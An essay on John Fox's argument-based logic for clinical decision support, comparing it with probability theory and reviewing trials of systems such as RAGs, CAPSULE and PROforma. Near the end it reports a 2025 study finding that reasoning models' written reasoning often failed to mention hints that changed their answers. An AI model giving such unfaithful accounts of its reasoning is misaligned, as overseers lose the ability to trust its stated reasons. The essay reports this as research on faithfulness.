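The best-known case for requiring degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which treats a degree of belief as a betting price. Someone who believes to degree 0.85 that a patient has cancer will pay 85p for a ticket worth £1 if he does. The theorem prover of Fox and colleagues ignores evidence for the negation of a claim, so it could give 0.85 to "cancer" and 0.4 to "no cancer" from different arguments. An agent that used these numbers as prices would pay £1.25 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays £1, and would lose 25p whether or not the patient had cancer. De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices violate the laws of probability can be made to lose in this way.

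The Dutch book argument assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket at which it would either buy or sell, and that it will accept any combination of bets that it would accept separately. Someone who only counts arguments doesn't have any prices, and a cautious doctor can reject the first assumption too. She might buy the cancer ticket for 20p or less, sell it for 60p or more, and refuse to bet in between. She can avoid a sure loss without having a precise probability.

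But a ranking can also be exploited. The "and" rule pairs each argument for one claim with each argument for another. If there are three arguments for cancer and two for diabetes, all with different grounds, the rule produces six arguments that the patient has both. A program that ranked claims by counting arguments would put "cancer and diabetes" above "cancer". It would then trade a bet on cancer, plus a small fee, for a bet on both diseases, even though the second bet can pay only if the first does. The program could avoid this by using the rule for splitting conjunctions to turn the six arguments into extra arguments for cancer, but their grounds would include irrelevant facts about diabetes. The problem doesn't arise when a program compares separate options, such as drugs on a list.

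Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, starts from assumptions about plausibility rather than bets. It assumes that the plausibility of a claim, given some evidence, is a single real number, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. It also assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and of B given A, and that logically equivalent claims get the same number. Given some further technical conditions, plausibilities must be probabilities, perhaps on a different scale.

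Fox rejected the first assumption because he thought evidence could support a claim by an unknown amount, in which case there may be no number to assign. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the symbolic versions of his logic. It is more of a problem for a version that gives each claim one number but doesn't follow the laws of probability, because its designer has to say which of the other assumptions is false.

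Dempster-Shafer theory, to which Ambler linked the Logic of Argument, offers an answer because in it, the support for "not A" doesn't depend only on the support for A. The theory combines two independent pieces of evidence for the same claim by Bernoulli's rule. The result of 0.85 goes to cancer, and the remaining 0.15 stays uncommitted instead of going to "no cancer". If there is also independent evidence against cancer, with a value of 0.4, the theory discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. That leaves about 0.77 for cancer, 0.09 against it and 0.14 uncommitted, which add up to 1 instead of 1.25. This gives Fox's numbers a consistent interpretation, but it still requires the evidence to be independent.

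### Parsons's probabilistic signs

Simon Parsons answered the probabilists by using probability to define the signs. In the system that Parsons, in *Normative argumentation and qualitative probability*, worked out, a + on a claim means that its probability rises, or at least does not fall. A + on the rule "if $a$ then $c$" means that

$$\Pr(c \mid a, X) \geq \Pr(c \mid \neg a, X)$$

whatever the state $X$ of the other things that influence $c$. If the rule has the sign ++, then $\Pr(c \mid a, X) = 1$. Parsons took the idea from Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, diagrams that show whether one variable makes another more or less likely without saying by how much.

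Two arguments about the same claim then combine as follows, where "?" means that the direction of change is undetermined and a dash means that the combination is impossible:

| | ++ | + | - | -- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **++** | ++ | ++ | ++ | – |
| **+** | ++ | + | ? | -- |
| **-** | ++ | ? | - | -- |
| **--** | – | -- | -- | -- |

In Parsons's example, he is ill, which makes him more likely to lose his job, and he does good research, which makes him less likely to lose it. Together these arguments give "?". When the database also records that he has embezzled money from his employer, which makes dismissal certain, the result becomes "++".

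Parsons proved that the system is sound, meaning that the changes it derives are correct according to probability theory. He also proved that it is complete, meaning that it derives every change it should, but only for reasoning from causes to effects. If polyps can cause cancer, and the probability of polyps rises, the system derives a rise in the probability of cancer. If the probability of cancer rises instead, probability theory implies that polyps have become more likely too, but the system can't derive this. This seriously restricts its use in medicine, because diagnosis mostly goes from effects to causes, as when a doctor suspects cancer because a patient has lost weight. Parsons thought the system would be straightforward to extend to such cases.

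The condition that a rule must hold whatever else is true also excludes some ordinary situations. In *Comparing normative argumentation to other probabilistic systems*, Parsons describes Jack, who is having a party and has two best friends, Cody and Evelyn. If either came alone, the party would be more likely to go well, but they are divorced and will fight if both come. The system can't represent this with two + rules. But the restriction lets it work out the effect of each argument separately.

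The greatest drawback is the "?" in the table, which means that one + and one - give an undetermined result. Ten + arguments and one - therefore do too, and the system has no basis for preferring the claim with more support. Hard decisions usually involve arguments on both sides, so this version will often fail to rank the options. To rank options by counting arguments, Fox and Parsons had to assume that all + arguments are equally strong, which they considered reasonable when nobody knows anything about their comparative strength.

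Parsons also worked out what counting assumes in terms of probability. The effect of an argument from $a$ to $c$ is the change in the probability of $a$, multiplied by the difference that $a$ makes to $c$:

$$\Delta\Pr(a) \times [\Pr(c \mid a) - \Pr(c \mid \neg a)]$$

Two arguments outweigh a third only if their combined effect is larger. In Parsons's example, there are two arguments that an academic is less likely to lose his job, because he is less likely to have embezzled and more likely to be doing good research. There is one argument that he is more likely to lose it, because he is less likely to be a good tutor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that embezzling adds 0.6 to the probability of dismissal, good research subtracts 0.1, and being a good tutor subtracts 0.2. If the probability of embezzlement falls by 0.1 and the probability of good research rises by 0.5, the probability of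 dismissal falls by 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. If the probability that he is a good tutor falls by 0.8, the probability of dismissal rises by 0.16. Overall, it rises by 0.05, even though counting the arguments would lead us to conclude that his job is safer.

Parsons showed that arguments can follow the laws of probability exactly, but did not show that counting arguments follows those laws. A designer who wants to rank the options and guarantee that the ranking agrees with probability theory has to supply information about how strong the arguments are.

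### How well simple rules work in practice

These examples show that counting can go wrong, but not how often it does. Fox and Krause pointed out that researchers already knew crude rules of this kind to be effective. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had argued this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each variable by a weight and adding up the results. Dawes found that models with equal weights often predicted nearly as well as models with weights fitted to the data, and better than experts did. Fitted weights can reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and if the variables are correlated, changing the weights makes little difference to the total.

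Dawes's results support counting when someone has chosen relevant variables and knows whether each one counts for or against the conclusion. They don't cover an argument like the one with a likelihood ratio of 1/20, which is much stronger than the others but perhaps applies to only a few patients. A rule can do well on average and still be wrong about those patients.

The 1980 comparison that Fox published with Barber and Bardhan has the same limitation. The rule-based program, which ranked diagnoses by the ratio of pros to cons, matched the Bayesian program's accuracy of about 70%, but this measure counts all mistakes equally, regardless of how serious they are. Fox and Krause also noted that in gastroenterology, doctors who have only the patient's history are often right much less than 70% of the time, because the symptoms leave so much uncertain. When the data are this uninformative, a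 better method of combining them may show little advantage.

In the most striking result, Fox reported in 2003 that RAGs gave the same risk classifications as the leading statistical software for each of 50 families with known genetics. Even if these families were a random sample, 50 agreements out of 50 would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 6%. The rules in RAGs also came from statistics, which makes the agreement less surprising. Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000), in *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, explain that RAGs implements referral guidelines based on the Claus model, a mathematical model derived from a study of 4,730 breast cancer cases. They compared it with Cyrillic, the established program, which uses the same model. Fox cites their paper for the 50-family result, but it describes a different experiment,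 with 18 invented cases.

The agreement is evidence that a few weighted rules can reproduce the classifications of a statistical model. The rules are useful because they are easier to follow, but the statistical work had to be done first. Two patients in an earlier study show why counting affected relatives would not be enough. Emery, Walton and colleagues (1999), in *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories*, asked 15 general practitioners to use RAGs in consultations with actors. One actor played Pam, whose mother had had cancer in both breasts, whose aunt had died of ovarian cancer and whose grandmother had died of breast cancer. The other played Sheila, whose mother, grandmother and great-aunt had all had breast cancer. Each woman had three affected relatives, but Cyrillic calculated the probability of carrying a harmful gene as 43% for Pam and 7% for Sheila. RAGs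 classified Pam as high risk and Sheila as low risk. The second result often surprised the doctors, and some may already have begun warning Sheila that her risk was raised.

In the 2000 experiment, 36 general practitioners each managed six cases with RAGs, six with Cyrillic and six with pen and paper. A panel of experts had decided in advance how each patient should be managed. The median doctor made the right decision in all six cases with RAGs, but in only three with either of the other methods. RAGs took a median of 178 seconds per case, compared with 203 for Cyrillic and 124 for pen and paper.

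This was a large improvement, but the experiment didn't compare arguments with probabilities as ways of reaching a conclusion. RAGs recommended what to do with the patient, whereas Cyrillic gave the doctors a numerical risk and left them to decide what to do. Cyrillic was also designed for clinical geneticists, and some of the doctors found its questions about cousins and great-aunts confusing. A program that used the Claus model directly and then recommended a referral might have done as well as RAGs. The doctors rarely ignored RAGs' advice, and when they made mistakes with RAGs, it was mainly because they had entered the family history incorrectly.

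## Whether explicit arguments make AI decisions easier to inspect

The RAGs experiment could not show whether the doctors had checked the program's reasons or just trusted it. Fox wanted people to be able to check such reasons. Wyatt credits him with anticipating the concerns about interpretability and safety that later became prominent in AI.

The claim that explicit arguments make AI decisions easier to inspect follows from storing reasons as objects, as Fox recommended in 2003. A program that keeps the grounds for each conclusion can display them, so a user or another program can check a particular ground. If that ground turns out to be false, the original program can withdraw any conclusion that has no other support.

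Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, simulated an exchange of this kind, without aiming for medical realism. One software agent has to treat Mrs Smith, an elderly patient who may have had a heart attack. It provisionally prefers aspirin to clopidogrel because aspirin is cheaper, and consults a second agent that specializes in drug safety. The second agent finds that her records list gastritis, which aspirin makes worse, and recommends clopidogrel. When the first agent requests the reason, it receives the argument about gastritis, adds it to its own arguments and changes its preference. A doctor reading the exchange could check whether Mrs Smith has gastritis, but couldn't do so if the second agent had sent only a score for each drug.

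"Transparent" can mean at least three things here. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision, and understandable if users can follow it. A system is correctable if users who see its reasons can notice and fix its errors. Fox's design does most for faithfulness, because the program ranks the options using the same arguments it displays. Researchers have to study users to find out whether the arguments are understandable or help anyone correct errors.

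### Rebutting, undercutting and grades of confidence

A user can rebut an argument by arguing that its conclusion is false, or undercut it by arguing that one of the facts or rules in its grounds is false. Users can undercut an argument only if they can see its grounds. Suppose a program concludes that a patient has an ulcer because he has pain after meals. A normal endoscopy rebuts the argument. Finding that the pain comes before meals undercuts it but leaves open whether he has an ulcer.

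Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues used these two kinds of attack to define five grades of confidence:

| Grade | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Supported | An argument, even one whose grounds contradict each other |
| Plausible | An argument with consistent grounds |
| Probable | As for plausible, and no consistent argument for the claim's negation |
| Confirmed | As for probable, and no consistent argument against any of the grounds |
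| Certain | An argument that needs no grounds, because the claim is a logical truth |

A claim gets the highest grade that any of its arguments earns. The paper's example is the inconsistent database with $p$ and not $p$ in it, which has six entries in full:

$$f_1: p \qquad f_2: \neg q \qquad f_3: s \qquad f_4: \neg p \qquad r_1: p \rightarrow q \qquad r_2: q \rightarrow r$$

The claim $p$ is plausible because f1 alone gives a consistent argument for it, but f4 gives a consistent argument for its negation. The claim $s$ is confirmed because it follows from f3 and the only arguments against it have contradictory grounds. It is not certain, because it depends on a fact in the database.

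The claim $r$ follows from f1, r1 and r2, which are consistent. The database gives no consistent argument for "not $r$", so $r$ is at least probable. It is not confirmed, because f4 undercuts the argument by contradicting f1. In their commentary, Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues call this argument plausible, while noting that nothing rebuts it. This seems to be a slip, since the argument is probable both by their own definitions and by Fox's 2003 restatement of the grades.

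The example also shows a problem with the grades. The only consistent argument for $r$ depends on $q$, which is graded plausible because f2 contradicts it. But $r$ gets a higher grade than $q$, because nobody has entered an argument against $r$ itself. Suppose doctors disagree about whether a patient has cancer, and the database contains a rule that patients with cancer need chemotherapy. The claim that she needs chemotherapy would be graded probable, even though the claim that she has cancer would be graded only plausible.

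The grades also don't reflect how strong the arguments are. A single consistent argument for the negation, however weak, reduces a confirmed claim to a plausible one. Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues therefore let users rank facts by priority. In their example, a patient has stomach pain immediately after meals, which suggests a gastric ulcer, and also some time later, which suggests a duodenal ulcer. The doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to have both ulcers. Without priorities, neither diagnosis is graded higher than plausible. The patient reports that the immediate pain is dominant, so the doctor gives that fact priority, and gastric ulcer then ranks above duodenal ulcer.

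### Words and numbers

Fox thought that words for uncertainty were useful because they summarize reasons. He suggested that someone who says she is possibly starting a cold means that she has grounds for thinking so, such as a sore throat, but also some reason for doubt, such as having had a cold the week before. He found a similar practice in a guideline from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. In his account, a cancer risk is "equivocal" if scientists have recognized a hazard and there is evidence both for and against it. A probability of 0.5 could describe either that situation or one with no evidence at all.

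The grades can also show a user what to examine next. If a claim is plausible but not probable, there is a counter-argument to look at. If it is probable but not confirmed, someone has cast doubt on one of its grounds.

But this works only for users who know the definitions. Most people take "probable" to mean more likely than not, but in this scheme a claim can be probable if it has one weak argument for it and none against it. Fox's own usage also changed, since his 1985 definition of "probable" allowed for evidence on the other side. Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues called their scheme an "interesting experiment" and did not offer it as an account of what the words mean in English.

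### Options, arguments and evidence in PROforma

Fox and his colleagues applied the decision procedure in a programming language called PROforma, which represents a clinical guideline as a network of decisions, plans, actions and enquiries (requests for information). For each decision, the guideline's author lists the options, writes arguments for and against them, and attaches a logical condition to each argument.

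*Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (Fox, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the running program tests each condition against the patient's data. If the condition holds, the program records the argument as a reason for or against the option, with an explanation and, if required, the supporting evidence. It then combines the reasons and updates its confidence in each option as more data arrive.

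In the simplest layout that Fox describes, a web page lists the options for a decision. The user can expand an option to see the arguments for and against it, then select an argument to see its logical structure and the evidence behind it. *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that uses this approach to assess patients with suspected breast cancer. It marks recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses. In one case, it recommended an ultrasound scan and advised against a mammogram. A doctor could open the arguments on both sides and follow links to the guideline and the research.

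Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, tried PROforma in a system that helps pharmacists monitor patients with high blood pressure. They found that arguments were a broadly successful way to present explanations. This was the developers' judgement, not the pharmacists', and Sutton had helped design the PROforma software they used.

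They also found several ways explanations could go wrong. An argument for one option is often an argument against another, and PROforma required a separate copy for each, so an author could correct one copy and forget the other. PROforma also had no standard way to draw arguments, so the team used another kind of diagram to discuss the guideline with medical experts. Translating those diagrams into PROforma made it harder to produce usable explanations.

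The reasons a program displays do not automatically match the ones it uses. The user reads a caption or description that the program's author writes separately from the logical condition. If the author changes the condition but not the text, the program will display a reason it no longer uses. Some of the reasoning may also happen outside PROforma. Sutton and colleagues calculated each patient's risk of cardiovascular disease in a separate program, partly because checking the formula was a job for a statistician or epidemiologist. PROforma could then give a high risk as a reason for treatment, but could not show how the risk had been calculated.

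### Trials of CAPSULE, CADMIUM and the breast assessment system

The trial of CAPSULE, a prescribing program, came closest to testing whether explanations help. Walton and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, asked 42 general practitioners to prescribe for 36 simulated patients. For some patients the doctors saw an alphabetical list of drugs, for others a list of the drugs that CAPSULE preferred, and for the rest that same list with explanations available. The median doctor overlooked a cheaper, equally effective drug in 50% of cases with the alphabetical list, 36% with the preferred list, and 35% when explanations were also available. The score for how closely prescriptions matched experts' recommendations was 6.0 with the alphabetical list, 6.8 with the preferred list, and 6.7 with explanations available.

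CAPSULE's recommendations therefore improved prescribing, but the explanations made almost no further difference. That doesn't show the explanations were useless, because a doctor who follows good advice blindly will do as well as one who studies the reasons. In 2003, Fox reported that doctors missed a cheaper drug 50% less often, but the rate fell from 50% to 35%, a reduction of about 30%.

CADMIUM, which Taylor, Fox and Todd-Pokropek evaluated in 1999, helps radiographers to interpret mammograms. It analyses features of the image and turns them into equally weighted arguments that an abnormality is malignant or benign. Radiographers used it to look for and diagnose abnormalities in a set of mammograms. Fox reports that they did clearly better with the program, but his summary doesn't give the number of radiographers or the size of the improvement. Like the main results of the CAPSULE trial,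 this result concerns the quality of decisions.

The breast assessment trial is easier to judge. Patkar and colleagues recruited 24 of the 36 clinicians they approached and wrote 15 hypothetical cases based on real patients. Each clinician worked through five cases with the system's advice and five without it, making four decisions about each patient: her genetic risk, which images to take, whether and how to do a biopsy, and what to do next. That gave 120 completed cases with advice and 120 without.

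| Journeys with at least one deviation from the guidelines | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | 60 | 16 |
| Potentially critical deviation | 16 | 1 |
| Potentially critical deviation, after which the patient was discharged | 10 | 1 |

The potentially critical deviations included failing to repeat a biopsy after an inconclusive result. The effect was large, although the patients were simulated and the clinicians had volunteered. But clinicians in the advice condition got the ticks, crosses and arguments together, and could have done well just by following the ticks, so the trial can't show how much the arguments contributed.

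None of the three trials tested whether users understood the arguments. In the trial by Patkar and colleagues, the number of clinicians who agreed that computerized decision support would benefit patient care rose from 6 to 16, which is evidence that they liked the system but doesn't show that they could follow its reasoning.

The breast assessment trial could not have measured error detection either. The system's recommendations matched the expert panel's for every decision in all 15 cases, and the researchers counted any departure from the panel as a deviation, so clinicians had no system mistakes to catch. To test whether arguments make a system correctable, researchers would need to include some wrong recommendations and see whether people who can read the arguments reject more of the wrong ones than people who see only the recommendations. The doctors' data-entry mistakes with RAGs give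 some reason for caution, because showing the grounds helps only if users check them.

### Errors in the knowledge base and in the weighing

An explanation can accurately reflect a system's knowledge base even when the medical information in it is wrong. In 2020, Fox, Khan and their colleagues built a COVID-19 system in about three weeks, using guidance published that March. It covered eight main decisions, including triage, diagnosis and prognosis. By the time they described the system in print, the guidance had changed so much that they expected to revise it significantly. The original version would still have shown users clear reasons for its advice, even where that advice was out of date.

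Explicit rules make some errors easier to find. One rule in the COVID-19 system infers a fever if the patient's temperature is above 38.6°C. A doctor who uses a threshold of 38°C can see where she disagrees and ask for a change. A missing argument is much harder to notice, because a list of reasons doesn't show whether it is complete.

Large systems are also harder to inspect. The breast assessment system had 125 arguments and facts, few enough for a panel of four consultants to review. The Oxford System of Medicine was meant to hold many thousands of facts, more than any doctor would read through. A doctor can still inspect the few arguments that bear on her patient, which is probably the most useful form of inspection in a clinic. But the people who maintain the system need other methods, such as running it on test cases.

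A complete and accurate list of arguments does not explain the ranking. CAPSULE compares the ratios of pros to cons, so a doctor who sees only the arguments might well expect a different order. She also needs to know this rule and why the designer chose it over subtracting cons from pros. The rule is easy to state, so the program is not seriously harder to understand, but displaying the arguments clearly does not justify the rule.

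A probabilist can also reply that Bayesian programs are open to inspection. In the ulcer example, a program could display the pain after meals as a reason for the diagnosis and add that it quadruples the odds. In the 1980s, a system for indigestion by David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones listed the findings for and against a diagnosis, with a numerical weight for each. Unlike a list of + signs, such a display lets the doctor see which findings matter most and whether an error in one of them would change the decision.

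It is harder to isolate the effect of one finding in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each one, given the variables that directly influence it. If two findings are related, the effect of one depends on whether the doctor already knows the other, so neither has a fixed weight. The program can still measure a finding's effect by removing it and recalculating. Fox's complaint that a probability doesn't show where it came from applies to a number on its own, but not to the network that produced it. His arguments include more about why someone accepted a rule, with links to the research, though a designer could attach the same references to a table of probabilities.

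### Argument-based explanation with chatbots and language models

Some recent systems keep Fox's link between the reasons and the decision. Castagna, Garton, Simon Parsons and colleagues (2023) built *EQRbot*, a chatbot that advises patients with chronic conditions. It uses argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, each with a list of critical questions. For an argument that relies on an expert, the questions include whether the expert is trustworthy and whether other experts agree. The system treats these questions as possible attacks on the argument and uses Dung's definitions to work out which arguments survive. It then fills in a text template from a surviving argument and sends the result to the patient, who can ask for more detail. The patient therefore sees an argument that the system used to reach its recommendation.

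A large language model can write a persuasive list of pros and cons without using it to reach its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may do better, but the result shows that written reasons can look like Fox's arguments without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

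In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) separated the arguments from the verdict. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores the strength of each. A fixed formula combines the scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result is high enough. A user who thinks an argument is bad can lower its score, and the system recalculates the verdict. Its accuracy was broadly similar to that of ordinary prompting methods.

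In this system, the arguments and their scores determine the output. But the scores come from the language model, and the user can't see why it gave one argument 0.9 and another 0.4. In PROforma, the author of the guideline chooses the weights and can be asked to defend them.
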